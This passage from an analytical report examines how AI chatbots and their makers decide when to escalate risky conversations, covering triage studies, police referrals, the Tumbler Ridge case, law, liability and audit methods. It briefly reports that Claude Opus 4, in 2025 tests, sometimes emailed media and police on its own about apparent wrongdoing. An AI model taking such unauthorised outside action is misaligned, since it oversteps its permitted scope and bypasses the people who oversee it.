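The psychologists also rated escalation only in conversations that contained risk, so the study doesn't show how the system treated people it wrongly flagged. In real use, almost all of its flags would be wrong. If 0.15% of users were at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate, fewer than one in 100 flags would be correct, given the system's sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 85%. The confidence interval for specificity is 78% to 91%, which gives a range of 0.6% to 1.5% for the share of correct flags.

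At that base rate, specificity would have to reach 99.86% for half of the flags to be correct. The test Areias and colleagues used to measure detection was too small to confirm such a figure, because only 136 of its 400 conversations were safe. Even if the system had flagged none of those 136, a false alarm rate of about 2% would still have been plausible. Confirming 99.86% would take roughly 2,200 safe conversations with no false alarms.

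The results also depended on how many psychologists had to see a danger for a conversation to count as risky. In the main analysis, one was enough, and 84% of the system's flags for harm to others were correct. When the researchers required a majority, the share fell to 55%, while the results for self-harm hardly changed. The psychologists therefore disagreed most about threats to other people, which are the cases most likely to lead to a police report.

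### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

Tests of medical triage usually include patients who can safely stay at home, so they measure both too little and too much escalation. The most widely reported is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which gave OpenAI's health product 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency. The product sent 51.6% of emergencies to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of to an emergency department, and rated 64.8% of non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were. It told none of the non-urgent patients to go to an emergency department, so the typical needless referral was to an ordinary appointment.

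The emergency figure comes from only four of the 60 cases, each involving either a severe asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check with strokes and other textbook emergencies, the product made no such errors in 128 responses.

Its crisis banner, which links to the 988 lifeline, appeared inconsistently. One case described a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case, but in none once the researchers added normal laboratory results. It appeared for only four of 14 written cases of suicidal thoughts, and more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. Moving a threshold would not correct this, because the banner did not respond consistently to danger.

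*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six other models on the same 60 cases. On the four emergencies, the models chose too low a level 17% of the time when they answered the original prompt with a letter from A to D. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and let the models reply freely, the figure was 50%. It was 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a letter.

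Every free reply that appeared to be a miss advised the patient to seek care the same day. Graders put that advice in the 24-to-48-hour category because the scale had nothing between that and going to an emergency department immediately. In 60% of the free replies, the advice also depended on something the patient should check or report, which a test with only one message cannot follow up. Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make it look worse. In an earlier experiment on another asthma case, three models that always recommended emergency care in their own words chose the emergency letter between 0% and 24% of the time.

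*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring where a model sets its thresholds for psychiatric danger. The researchers wrote 112 cases at four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. The chatbots gave too low a level to 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency. Two of the researchers are Microsoft employees and a third is a contractor there. Microsoft makes health chatbots and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

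The chatbots ranked the cases in much the same order of urgency, although their accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. They differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. The researchers therefore created a fixed rule for each chatbot that could change its labels to other levels without reversing their order. On reworded descriptions of the same cases, these rules raised average accuracy from 51% to 68%, and no chatbot missed more emergencies than before. This suggests that a company can correct some needless escalation without retraining the model, though the researchers have not shown that the rules work on new cases.

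Relabelling cannot correct the error when a model has misunderstood the danger. In 20 of the 23 missed emergencies, the chatbots recognised that someone was deteriorating badly or could not stay safe, but often chose a lower level because the person was not suicidal or violent. Seven of the 15 chatbots made this mistake with a person who had barely eaten for five days because of severe panic. The chatbots also stated high confidence in all 23 cases, so their confidence could not be used to spot the errors.

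In smaller tests, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* examined three chatbots on respiratory questions, and *Large language models for late-life depression* examined three on depression in older people. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviewed studies of triage tools, including some that real patients had used.

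| Test | Too little urgency | Too much urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health | 51.6% of emergencies | 64.8% of non-urgent cases |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, 15 chatbots | 5.5% of emergencies | 53.8% of routine cases |
| Respiratory questions, three chatbots | 4.7% to 13.3% of replies | 5.3% to 7.3% of replies |
| Late-life depression, three chatbots | 10.0% to 22.2% of replies | 7.8% to 11.1% of replies |
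| Primary care tools, several studies | 2% to 17% of assessments | 8% to 29% of assessments |

The rows are not directly comparable because some figures are shares of emergencies or non-urgent cases, and others are shares of everything in the test. For example, the rate of too little urgency among the respiratory replies rises to between 8% and 22% when only high-risk cases are included.

In both of the smaller tests, the chatbot that missed the fewest dangers also made the fewest needless referrals. It must have been better at telling the cases apart, since lowering a threshold reduces missed dangers but increases needless referrals. However, the differences in needless referrals were small enough to be chance. Among the chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more, which is the usual trade-off.

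A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of a model's errors are missed emergencies and how many are unnecessary escalations. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right triage level 89% of the time, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies. A program that sent every patient to an emergency department would have scored 50% without missing an emergency.

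### From scripted users to real ones

Scripts give every model the same words, so researchers can use them to see how models differ and what changes their behaviour. If a new version drops a referral that the old one repeated, or a banner disappears when someone adds a blood test to the script, the user cannot be the reason for the change.

Controlled tests are a less reliable guide to how often a model will be right. Weilnhammer and colleagues' messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed to choose the right level. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, from a diagnostic research centre at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own. Its accuracy dropped sharply when real people supplied the information, partly because they left things out or misread its replies.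 *CARE-Bench* (2026) adds that a test with a single fixed message cannot show whether a system changes its advice as a patient reveals more.

A simulated user faces no consequences for being honest. The script written by Nepal and colleagues had the simulated user disclose suicidal thoughts however the chatbot responded, so the test could not detect a policy that frightens people into silence. Most of the tests also used models without the instructions and safety filters that companies add to their products.

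The greatest difficulty is that the tester decides whether the danger in a script is real. Suppose a tester writes one script in which a man with a resignation letter is only changing jobs and another in which he plans to die on Friday. If both scripts are identical up to "After Friday I won't be anybody's problem any more", the model cannot tell them apart at that point. Sending help would score better in a test with equal numbers of each script, but asking him what he means would score better if there were 999 job changes for every planned suicide. The right threshold for real users depends on what share of the people who write such a sentence are in danger, which a tester can only guess.

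## How deployed chatbots and their makers escalate

Unlike testers, the companies that run chatbots have access to real conversations and could try to find out how many of the people who send a given message are in danger. But they must decide how to respond to each message before they know what the user will do.

### From an automated flag to a police report

OpenAI's procedure for violence begins with automated systems that scan users' messages and behaviour. In April 2026, OpenAI said these systems included classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with a database of known harmful ones. Trained reviewers then examine the flagged conversation, the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They may dismiss the case, find that the user broke the rules, or refer the case for a deeper investigation, in which staff use structured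 criteria to assess the overall risk. If the investigation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI can also ban the user, and most bans don't lead to a police report. To ban a user, reviewers only need to find that the user broke the rules, which they can check by reading the conversation. Reporting someone to the police requires them to predict what that person will do. Users can also appeal a ban, which they can't do with a police visit that has already happened.

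OpenAI's commitment to report has become firmer. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company wrote that it "may" tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm, but under its April 2026 policy it does tell them. It also wrote in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Under that 2025 policy, the man with the resignation letter might get a crisis number, but OpenAI would not refer his case to the police.

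In May 2026 OpenAI announced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about warning signs in earlier conversations. ChatGPT uses them in later conversations for a limited time if a serious safety concern arises. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 Instant's score for safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could do more damage than one misread message because it may affect how ChatGPT interprets several later conversations.

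### Two figures about different dangers

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the company made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. That number looks tiny beside OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The referrals concern possible violence to others, while the 0.15% concerns people who may harm themselves, whom OpenAI had said it was not reporting to the police. The two figures therefore don't show what share of suicidal users OpenAI reports. OpenAI's announcement didn't include how many users show signs of planning violence, so readers can't judge from it whether 200 referrals is many or few. Rijo adds that the announcement also left out which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests and how the total compared with earlier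 quarters.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, citing two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a Brazilian farmer, aged 36, who allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, who is eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son.

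His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts question the limits of such evidence and stress that the whole conversation needs to be examined. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, an innocent man lost almost two months of freedom, a far greater harm than the brief police visit assumed in the earlier calculations. Counting back 54 days from his release puts the arrest in June, so his case was probably not among the 200 referrals made between July and September.

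### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of a user in British Columbia who had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article on American reporting law, about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that, from what the company could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

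On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, five of them students, and then died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported about 25 injured. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found that the user had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning offenders had missed.

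O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account to the police. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on these criteria to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI probably loosened some of them before the attack, but too late for this account. A company that lowers its threshold has to reopen old cases to apply the change to people it has already banned.

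In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, Sharma (2026) counted 38 lawsuits filed in the federal court for northern California over the shooting. Families filed seven in April, thirty more followed in September, and the province and the local school board filed theirs on 21 September. The province wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a new school, among other costs. It accuses the company of failing to warn the police and of letting a user it had banned back onto ChatGPT.

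The complaint contains a mixture of facts that OpenAI accepts and allegations that no court had tested when Sharma wrote.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account in June 2025 | OpenAI confirms it |
| OpenAI did not refer the account to the police when it banned it | OpenAI confirms it |
| The attacker used a second account | OpenAI confirms it |
| Reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended telling the police | The province alleges it |
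| Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them | The province alleges it |
| The attacker used ChatGPT to plan the shooting | The province alleges it |
| A call to the police could have prevented the shooting | The province asserts it |

The province cites whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal for its claim about Altman, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. The province has apparently not read the shooter's chats. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the attorney general's statement that OpenAI would not hand them over, and Sharma says the province plans to amend its complaint once it has them. OpenAI has said it will answer the claims in British Columbia, which it calls the appropriate forum.

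### Was the threshold wrong?

With any workable threshold, a company will sometimes fail to report a person who goes on to kill. In the earlier example with overlapping scores, the best cutoff for sending the police caught only about 5 of the 100 people in danger. A single miss therefore can't show that OpenAI's threshold was too high. Whether it was too high depends on how many other users had equally worrying conversations and harmed nobody.

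Eight deaths count as 8,000 units of harm on the scale used earlier, leaving aside the injured. If a police visit does 50 units of harm and would prevent 40% of such attacks, the threshold for reporting is 50/3,200, or about 1.6%. But the attack came almost eight months after the ban, and a visit in June might have had little effect by February. If a visit would have prevented only 10% of attacks, the threshold rises to about 6.3%. Under either assumption, OpenAI should have reported the account if one in ten similar users went on to attack, but not if only one in 1,000 did. If one in 30 did, the answer depends on how much a visit would have helped.

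Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, quotes the province's assertion that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy". That may be true, but it would be true even if a call had only a small chance of preventing the attack, and the threshold depends on how large that chance was.

OpenAI may have been right in June that no attack was imminent. If so, the problem was the requirement of imminence, not how the reviewers applied it. A company could instead report anyone who seems likely to attack within a year, but it would have to report many more people, and the police would have to watch each of them for months.

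Better evidence supports OpenAI's other change, which was to stop expecting users to state a target, means and timing. The American study of school attacks described earlier found in 2002 that few attackers threaten their target directly.

The case also exposes a weakness of bans. Once a company bans a user, it can no longer see what that user tells the chatbot unless it recognises the next account. OpenAI is adding a similar measure. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. This could stop the chatbot from feeding an obsession, but it could also end the conversation just before the user names a target.

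### Alerts to parents and chosen contacts

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult user name another adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to reach out first. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.

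If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a brief email, text or app notification. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in and links to expert guidance. It contains no chat details or transcripts. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

The warning to the user may help even if the reviewers never send an alert. The man with the letter could call his sister, or reply that he was only talking about his job. A review that takes an hour is fast enough if he plans to attempt suicide on Friday, but not if he has already taken an overdose. ChatGPT therefore still has to direct users to emergency services in the most urgent cases.

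Consent also reduces the harm of a false alarm, so a company can reasonably use a lower threshold for these alerts than for calling the police. But the feature helps only people who have enrolled. Suppose 10% of people in danger have named a contact, the system detects half of them, and an alert prevents 20% of the harm they face. The feature then prevents 1% of the harm overall. People who confide in a chatbot because they don't want to burden their family may be especially unlikely to enroll.

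Parental alerts work in much the same way. Parents can link their account to their teenager's but cannot read the conversations. If automated systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message or push notification, sharing only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. Constantin reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has also told linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

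A teenager has less control over an alert than an adult who picks the contact. The interviews with survivors of assault showed that some adolescents avoid seeking help because they don't want their parents to know. A parent may also be part of the problem. For these teenagers, an alert to a parent can be more frightening than a call from a stranger, even though it is a milder step than a police report.

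### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic, which makes Claude, also reported users to the police in autumn 2026. On 26 September, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's monitoring sent the messages to human reviewers, who reported them (Constantin, 2026, *'You are never truly anonymous'*). Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. The sheriff said she told deputies she used AI like a "diary".

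Prosecutors charged her under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The charge is a second-degree felony, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Even a conviction would not show whether the danger Anthropic reported was real, because the offence is making the threat, whether or not she planned to carry it out. The message about the gun is a good reason to take the threat more seriously, but many gun owners write angry things they never act on.

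A South Korean case looks much more clearly like a false alarm. On 24 November a man in his forties, annoyed by Claude's answers, wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. Anthropic passed the message and his user information to the FBI, which alerted the South Korean police, according to local reports. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) reports that officers traced him through his internet address and went to his flat on 2 December. The man said he had been angry and had sworn at the chatbot as a joke. *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (New Vision, 2026), an AFP story, adds that a tactical unit was on standby. Police found nothing hazardous and closed the case.

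Officers arrived eight days after the message, although 김 reports that Anthropic passed it on immediately. A man who really had explosives could have used them by then. Delays like this reduce the share of harm that a report averts, which raises the threshold for reporting. But this false alarm doesn't prove that Anthropic's threshold was too low, since even at a threshold of 12.5%, seven out of eight reports just above the cutoff would be false alarms. Tumbler Ridge likewise doesn't prove that OpenAI's threshold was too high.

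*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another referral over an alleged threat to Anthropic's chief executive in San Francisco. A company might reasonably react faster to threats against its own staff because it knows the target and can assess how exposed that person is. But it might also set a lower threshold for its own safety than for a stranger's, because missing a threat to its staff would affect it more directly.

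Anthropic's privacy policy permits it to give personal data to the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. That is broader than OpenAI's standard for referrals, since it covers property and doesn't require the danger to be imminent. But because the policy only covers what Anthropic may do, users can't tell from it how much danger leads the company to act. Brinsa points out that Anthropic had published no threshold for police referrals.

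Anthropic has separate rules for Claude itself. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to direct users to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever a life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has restricted it to other subjects. Anthropic also tells Claude to essentially rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation for now, because it believes that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could be serious and that society has not prepared for AI whistleblowers.

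That restriction responds to behaviour Anthropic had seen in tests. In 2025 the company reported that Claude Opus 4, when given access to a computer and told to act boldly, sometimes emailed the media and law enforcement about apparent wrongdoing. Under Anthropic's rule, people decide whether to contact the police, because they can look for further evidence and be held responsible for their mistakes.

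### Facebook's suicide alerts

Facebook began sending emergency services to suicidal users several years before chatbots became popular. In 2017 it started using software to search posts and live videos for signs of suicide. Human reviewers checked what the software found and could show the user support resources or contact local emergency services. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the previous year. That is almost ten a day, compared with about two referrals a day by OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026.

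The difference between Facebook and OpenAI reflects policy more than the amount of danger. Facebook called emergency services about users who might harm themselves, while OpenAI has reserved police referrals for threats to others. Facebook also had evidence that a chatbot company lacks, because nobody else is present in a conversation with a chatbot. Friends could reply to a Facebook post, and comments such as "Are you OK?" helped the software distinguish a cry for help from a joke.

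Facebook users did not have to opt in, unlike users of Trusted Contact, and the company did not run the system in the European Union, where data protection law is stricter. Zuckerberg's figure is the number of people responders reached, some of whom may have been in no danger. It does not measure how many lives the system saved or how many people stopped posting about suicide because of it.

### What the law requires

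American law allows chatbot companies to report most threats but does not require it. Van Dort explains that the Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving customers' communications to the government, but makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Canadian law has a similar exception. In Van Dort's view, OpenAI therefore broke no reporting law by not reporting the Tumbler Ridge account, and could legally have called the police if it had believed there was an emergency.

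Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referring users who express them to a crisis service. The law doesn't require operators to alert relatives or the police. Operators must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

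An operator risks a lawsuit by failing to show a crisis number but not by showing one unnecessarily. That will encourage operators to show the number to people like the man with the letter, whose message may not express suicidal thoughts. This does little harm, since by the earlier calculation showing a crisis number was justified at a probability of only 0.5%.

Van Dort proposes a duty to report serious threats as well, modelled on the American law on child sexual abuse material. Under that law, a provider that knows of such material must report it to a national tipline, which forwards the report to the relevant police force. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for failing to report, but no provider has to search for the material. Under Van Dort's proposal, experts would decide which threat reports to send to the police. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires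 large online platforms to tell the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety.

The analogy with child abuse material is imperfect because assessing a threat in a chatbot conversation requires predicting what the user will do. An abusive image is illegal whatever its owner does next, so a reviewer can often recognise it by looking. Experts at a tipline would face the same low base rate as a company's reviewers, but they would have no commercial stake in the answer and could compare reports from several companies about one person. Van Dort concedes that such a law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, in which the company saw no clear and imminent threat.

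Courts could also create a duty without new legislation. British Columbia bases its main claim on the duty that the *Tarasoff* ruling imposed on Californian therapists. According to Sharma, no court has applied that duty to an AI company. OpenAI had both trained reviewers to read the conversations and a procedure for calling the police, which supports the province's claim. But a therapist knows the patient and has clinical training, while a reviewer may have seen only a few messages. Tatiana Tarasoff was easy to identify from what the patient said. If reviewers in June had not identified a particular victim, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to an entire town.

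Other cases concern harm to users themselves. OpenAI reported that a court had coordinated mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. If the plaintiffs win because OpenAI failed to act on warning signs, companies might reconsider their policy of not reporting self-harm to the police, even though self-harm raises different questions about privacy and consent.

### When companies pay only for misses

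A company will tend to set its threshold by the costs it bears itself. Let *r* be the share of a report's harm that the company bears, and *m* its share of the harm from a miss. Its own threshold is then

*p* = (*r* / *m*) × *c* / (*eH*)

If the two shares are equal, the company's threshold matches the one that minimises total harm. With the earlier values for a single police visit, that threshold is 12.5%. The table shows how the company's threshold changes with its share of the costs.

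| Share of a report's harm the company bears | Share of a miss's harm the company bears | Company's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 2% | 2% | 12.5% |
| 2% | 20% | 1.25% |
| 20% | 20% | 12.5% |

The company in the first row faces little risk of being sued over a death. It reports too rarely, and some liability for misses would improve its decisions. Past a certain point, more liability makes the company report too often. In the third row, the company's reporting threshold is a tenth of what it should be.

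In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 users are in danger. With the same overlapping scores, a threshold of 12.5% would send police to about 7 people in danger and 25 others, and a threshold of 1.25% would send them to about 39 people in danger and 1,160 others. If visits avert 40% of deaths, the extra visits at the lower threshold would prevent about 13 deaths, or 13,000 units of harm, but cause about 58,500 units. Most of the harm they cause would fall on users whom officers frighten or take to hospital.

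The threshold could fall further if a report were enough to protect the company in court. Calling the police would then spare the company its whole share of the loss, even if they arrived too late to help. The company would have no reason to ask whether police visits work. Without effectiveness in its calculation, the threshold in the third row would fall from 1.25% to 0.5%.

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for danger. British Columbia's claim depends heavily on what OpenAI's reviewers knew and recommended. A company that never reviewed conversations for danger would have no recommendation for its leaders to overrule. The province also claims that OpenAI publicly committed to detecting and referring threats but did so carelessly, so a company might decide that it is safer to promise nothing. If courts punish missed threats only when a company was looking for them, companies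 that look may search less and report more of the people they find.

Lawmakers could try to balance these incentives by making companies liable for careless reports as well as careless failures to report, as in the last row of the table. They could also protect a company that followed a reasonable procedure, whatever happened afterwards. The families of eight victims can sue, and a user who had a needless police visit can try to, but people who kept quiet because they might be reported have no case to bring.

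## How to audit an escalation threshold

An auditor can look at the whole policy, including the users nobody reported and those who came to no harm, whereas a court looks at one case at a time, usually after somebody has died. Finding out what happened to all these users is hard, because an escalation can change the outcome and companies rarely follow up with users whose cases they don't escalate.

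### The cost ratio behind a threshold

An organisation that escalates when the probability of danger reaches *t* behaves as if a miss were (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio is 49 at a threshold of 2% and 9 at a threshold of 10%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates the 10% threshold with a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer. For a 2% threshold, an auditor can similarly ask managers whether they would accept 49 needless alerts to relatives to send one that was needed.

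In this ratio, a miss counts as the loss of the net gain that escalating would have brought, which is less than a whole death. With the earlier values for a single police visit, a death counts as 20 times as bad as a visit, but a miss counts as only seven times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 12.5%. A manager who used 20 instead of seven in the formula would get a threshold of 4.8% and send the police far too often.

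Many organisations have no number to audit, only words such as "imminent" and "credible", so the auditor has to infer the threshold from decisions. The share of reports that turn out to be justified is a poor guide, because it averages obvious emergencies with borderline cases. If a quarter of a company's police reports are justified, its threshold might still be 5%. The weakest cases that reviewers escalated and the strongest that they dismissed are a better guide. The auditor could also give reviewers invented files with varying evidence and find the point at which half of the reviewers escalate, much as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did with language models.

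Comparing teams' thresholds can show that nobody chose how to weigh misses against false alarms. Suppose one team alerts a trusted contact at a 2% chance of danger and another alerts parents at 20%. The first team is acting as if a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second as if it were four times as bad. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as adult users having consented to the alerts, but somebody should be able to state it.

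### Checking the probabilities

To check calibration, an auditor groups cases by the probability the detector gave them and counts how many were really dangerous. Of 2,000 cases scored at about 2%, roughly 40 should be dangerous. Chance would usually produce between 28 and 52, so a count of 45 is unremarkable, while a count of 80 would mean that the detector understates the danger by half. Small groups are much less informative. Of 100 cases scored at 16%, anywhere from 9 to 23 could be dangerous by chance, so the detector could easily pass even if the true rate was 10%.

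The area under the curve measures only ranking, so it can't detect this kind of error. If a detector's probabilities were all ten times too low, a 20% case would be scored as 2%, and the response would be a crisis number instead of the emergency dispatch listed for 20% in the earlier table of responses.

Good calibration isn't sufficient either. If one user in 1,000 is in danger, a program that gives every user a probability of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but useless. The auditor therefore also needs to measure whether acting on the probabilities does any good.

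### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced such a measure, now common in medicine. It counts the true alarms and subtracts the false ones, after weighting the false ones by the cost ratio that the threshold implies:

Net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

TP is the number of true alarms, FP is the number of false alarms, and *n* is the number of people covered. At a threshold of 2%, 49 false alarms cancel out one true alarm.

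In the example of 100,000 users, the detector raised 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. At a threshold of 1%, the false alarms offset 4,995/99, or about 50, true ones, leaving a net benefit equal to about 40 true alarms with no false ones. At 2%, they offset 4,995/49, or about 102, so the net benefit is about −12. Flagging is therefore better than alerting no one at 1% but worse at 2%. The two options are equal at a threshold of 1.8%, which is the detector's positive predictive value.

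The table gives net benefit per 100,000 users. Alerting no one always scores zero. The last column shows the result after the human review in the same example, which left 81 true alarms and about 250 false ones.

| Threshold | Alert everyone | Detector alone | Detector and reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90.0 | 89.5 | 81.0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 85.0 | 80.8 |
| 1% | −909 | 39.5 | 78.5 |
| 2% | −1,939 | −11.9 | 75.9 |
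| 16% | −18,929 | −861 | 33.4 |

A decision curve plots these figures against the threshold. The detector alone is best for a very mild response, such as a line of text that managers would be willing to show to 1,000 people to reach one in danger. For any response that needs a threshold of 1% or more, adding the reviewers is better. The detector here only flags or doesn't flag. If a detector produces probabilities, the auditor moves the cutoff along with the threshold and recounts the alarms at each point.

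The last column leaves out the burden of doing the reviews. Vickers and colleagues describe how to account for it by asking how many people one would put through a perfect test to find one real case. If managers would accept 200 reviews per real case, each review subtracts 1/200 of a true alarm from the net benefit, and 5,085 reviews subtract about 25. The net benefit at 16% then falls from 33.4 to 8.

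Useful thresholds can be very low when harm is rare and the response is gentle. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* applied the method to people receiving opioid agonist treatment, such as methadone, to predict self-harm or suicide within 30 days. Up to a threshold of 0.06%, screening everyone did about as well as using the prediction model. Above that, the model did better, and at 0.15% it identified 69% of the people who went on to harm themselves. That threshold implies that a miss is about 670 times as bad as a needless screening, a ratio that may be reasonable for a few questions from a nurse but would be far too high for a police visit.

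Net benefit also gives every true alarm the same value, so if a response helps one group far more than another, the auditor should draw a separate curve for each group. Vickers and colleagues mention a version of the method for models that predict the benefit of treatment instead of the risk.

They also argue that someone who must choose now should take the option with the higher expected value, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. For example, a person hurrying home should catch the bus that has been faster on average. They accept, though, that confidence intervals help in deciding whether to ask for more data, and an auditor has that option.

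### The missing outcomes

Calculating any of the figures so far requires knowing who was in danger. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. A judge deciding on bail, for example, learns whether a defendant reoffends only if the defendant is released. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child maltreatment hotline, whose staff learn the outcome only for the calls they pursue. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links the problem to verification bias, an older medical term for the bias that arises when only some patients receive the definitive test.

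Chatbot companies have this problem with the people they didn't flag. Suppose a company confirms all 90 true alarms but hears of only two of the ten misses, perhaps because two families sued. Its detector will appear to have a sensitivity of 98% instead of 90%. Making cautious assumptions about the missing outcomes doesn't narrow the answer much. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges instead of single answers for cases in which the decision-maker knew things that aren't in the record. When harm is rare, such a range can be enormous. If the auditor traces 99% of the unflagged users and finds the ten misses among them, the 949 people left untraced could all be misses too, so the detector's sensitivity could be anything from 9% to 90%.

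The people who were flagged present the opposite problem, because a successful escalation removes the evidence that it was needed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a "victim of its own success" when this happens. In the paper's example, a program predicts dangerously low blood pressure, the staff give fluids and steroids, and the blood pressure never falls, so the prediction appears to have been wrong.

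If every flagged user in the example receives help, and the help averts 40% of the harm, 54 of the 90 true alarms still end in harm, so the positive predictive value appears to be 1.1% instead of 1.8%, and sensitivity 84% instead of 90%. If the help averted 90% of the harm, the apparent sensitivity would be 47%, and a manager who knew only that figure might scrap a detector that was saving dozens of people.

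Harmful interventions distort the record in the other direction. In the Pittsburgh study, hospitalisation roughly doubled deaths by suicide or overdose among the judgement-call patients. If a program had picked out those patients, the added deaths would have made it look about twice as precise. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines such cases, in which a model stays accurate after deployment while its use hurts people. It adds that a decline in a model's ability to rank patients may be a sign that the model is helping.

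Retraining can entrench the mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which a model learns only from the people it has accepted. Everyone it accepts confirms its prediction, so each update pushes it towards the most extreme setting available. A detector that learns only from escalated conversations could likewise become increasingly confident in the signs it already uses.

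### Ways to recover them

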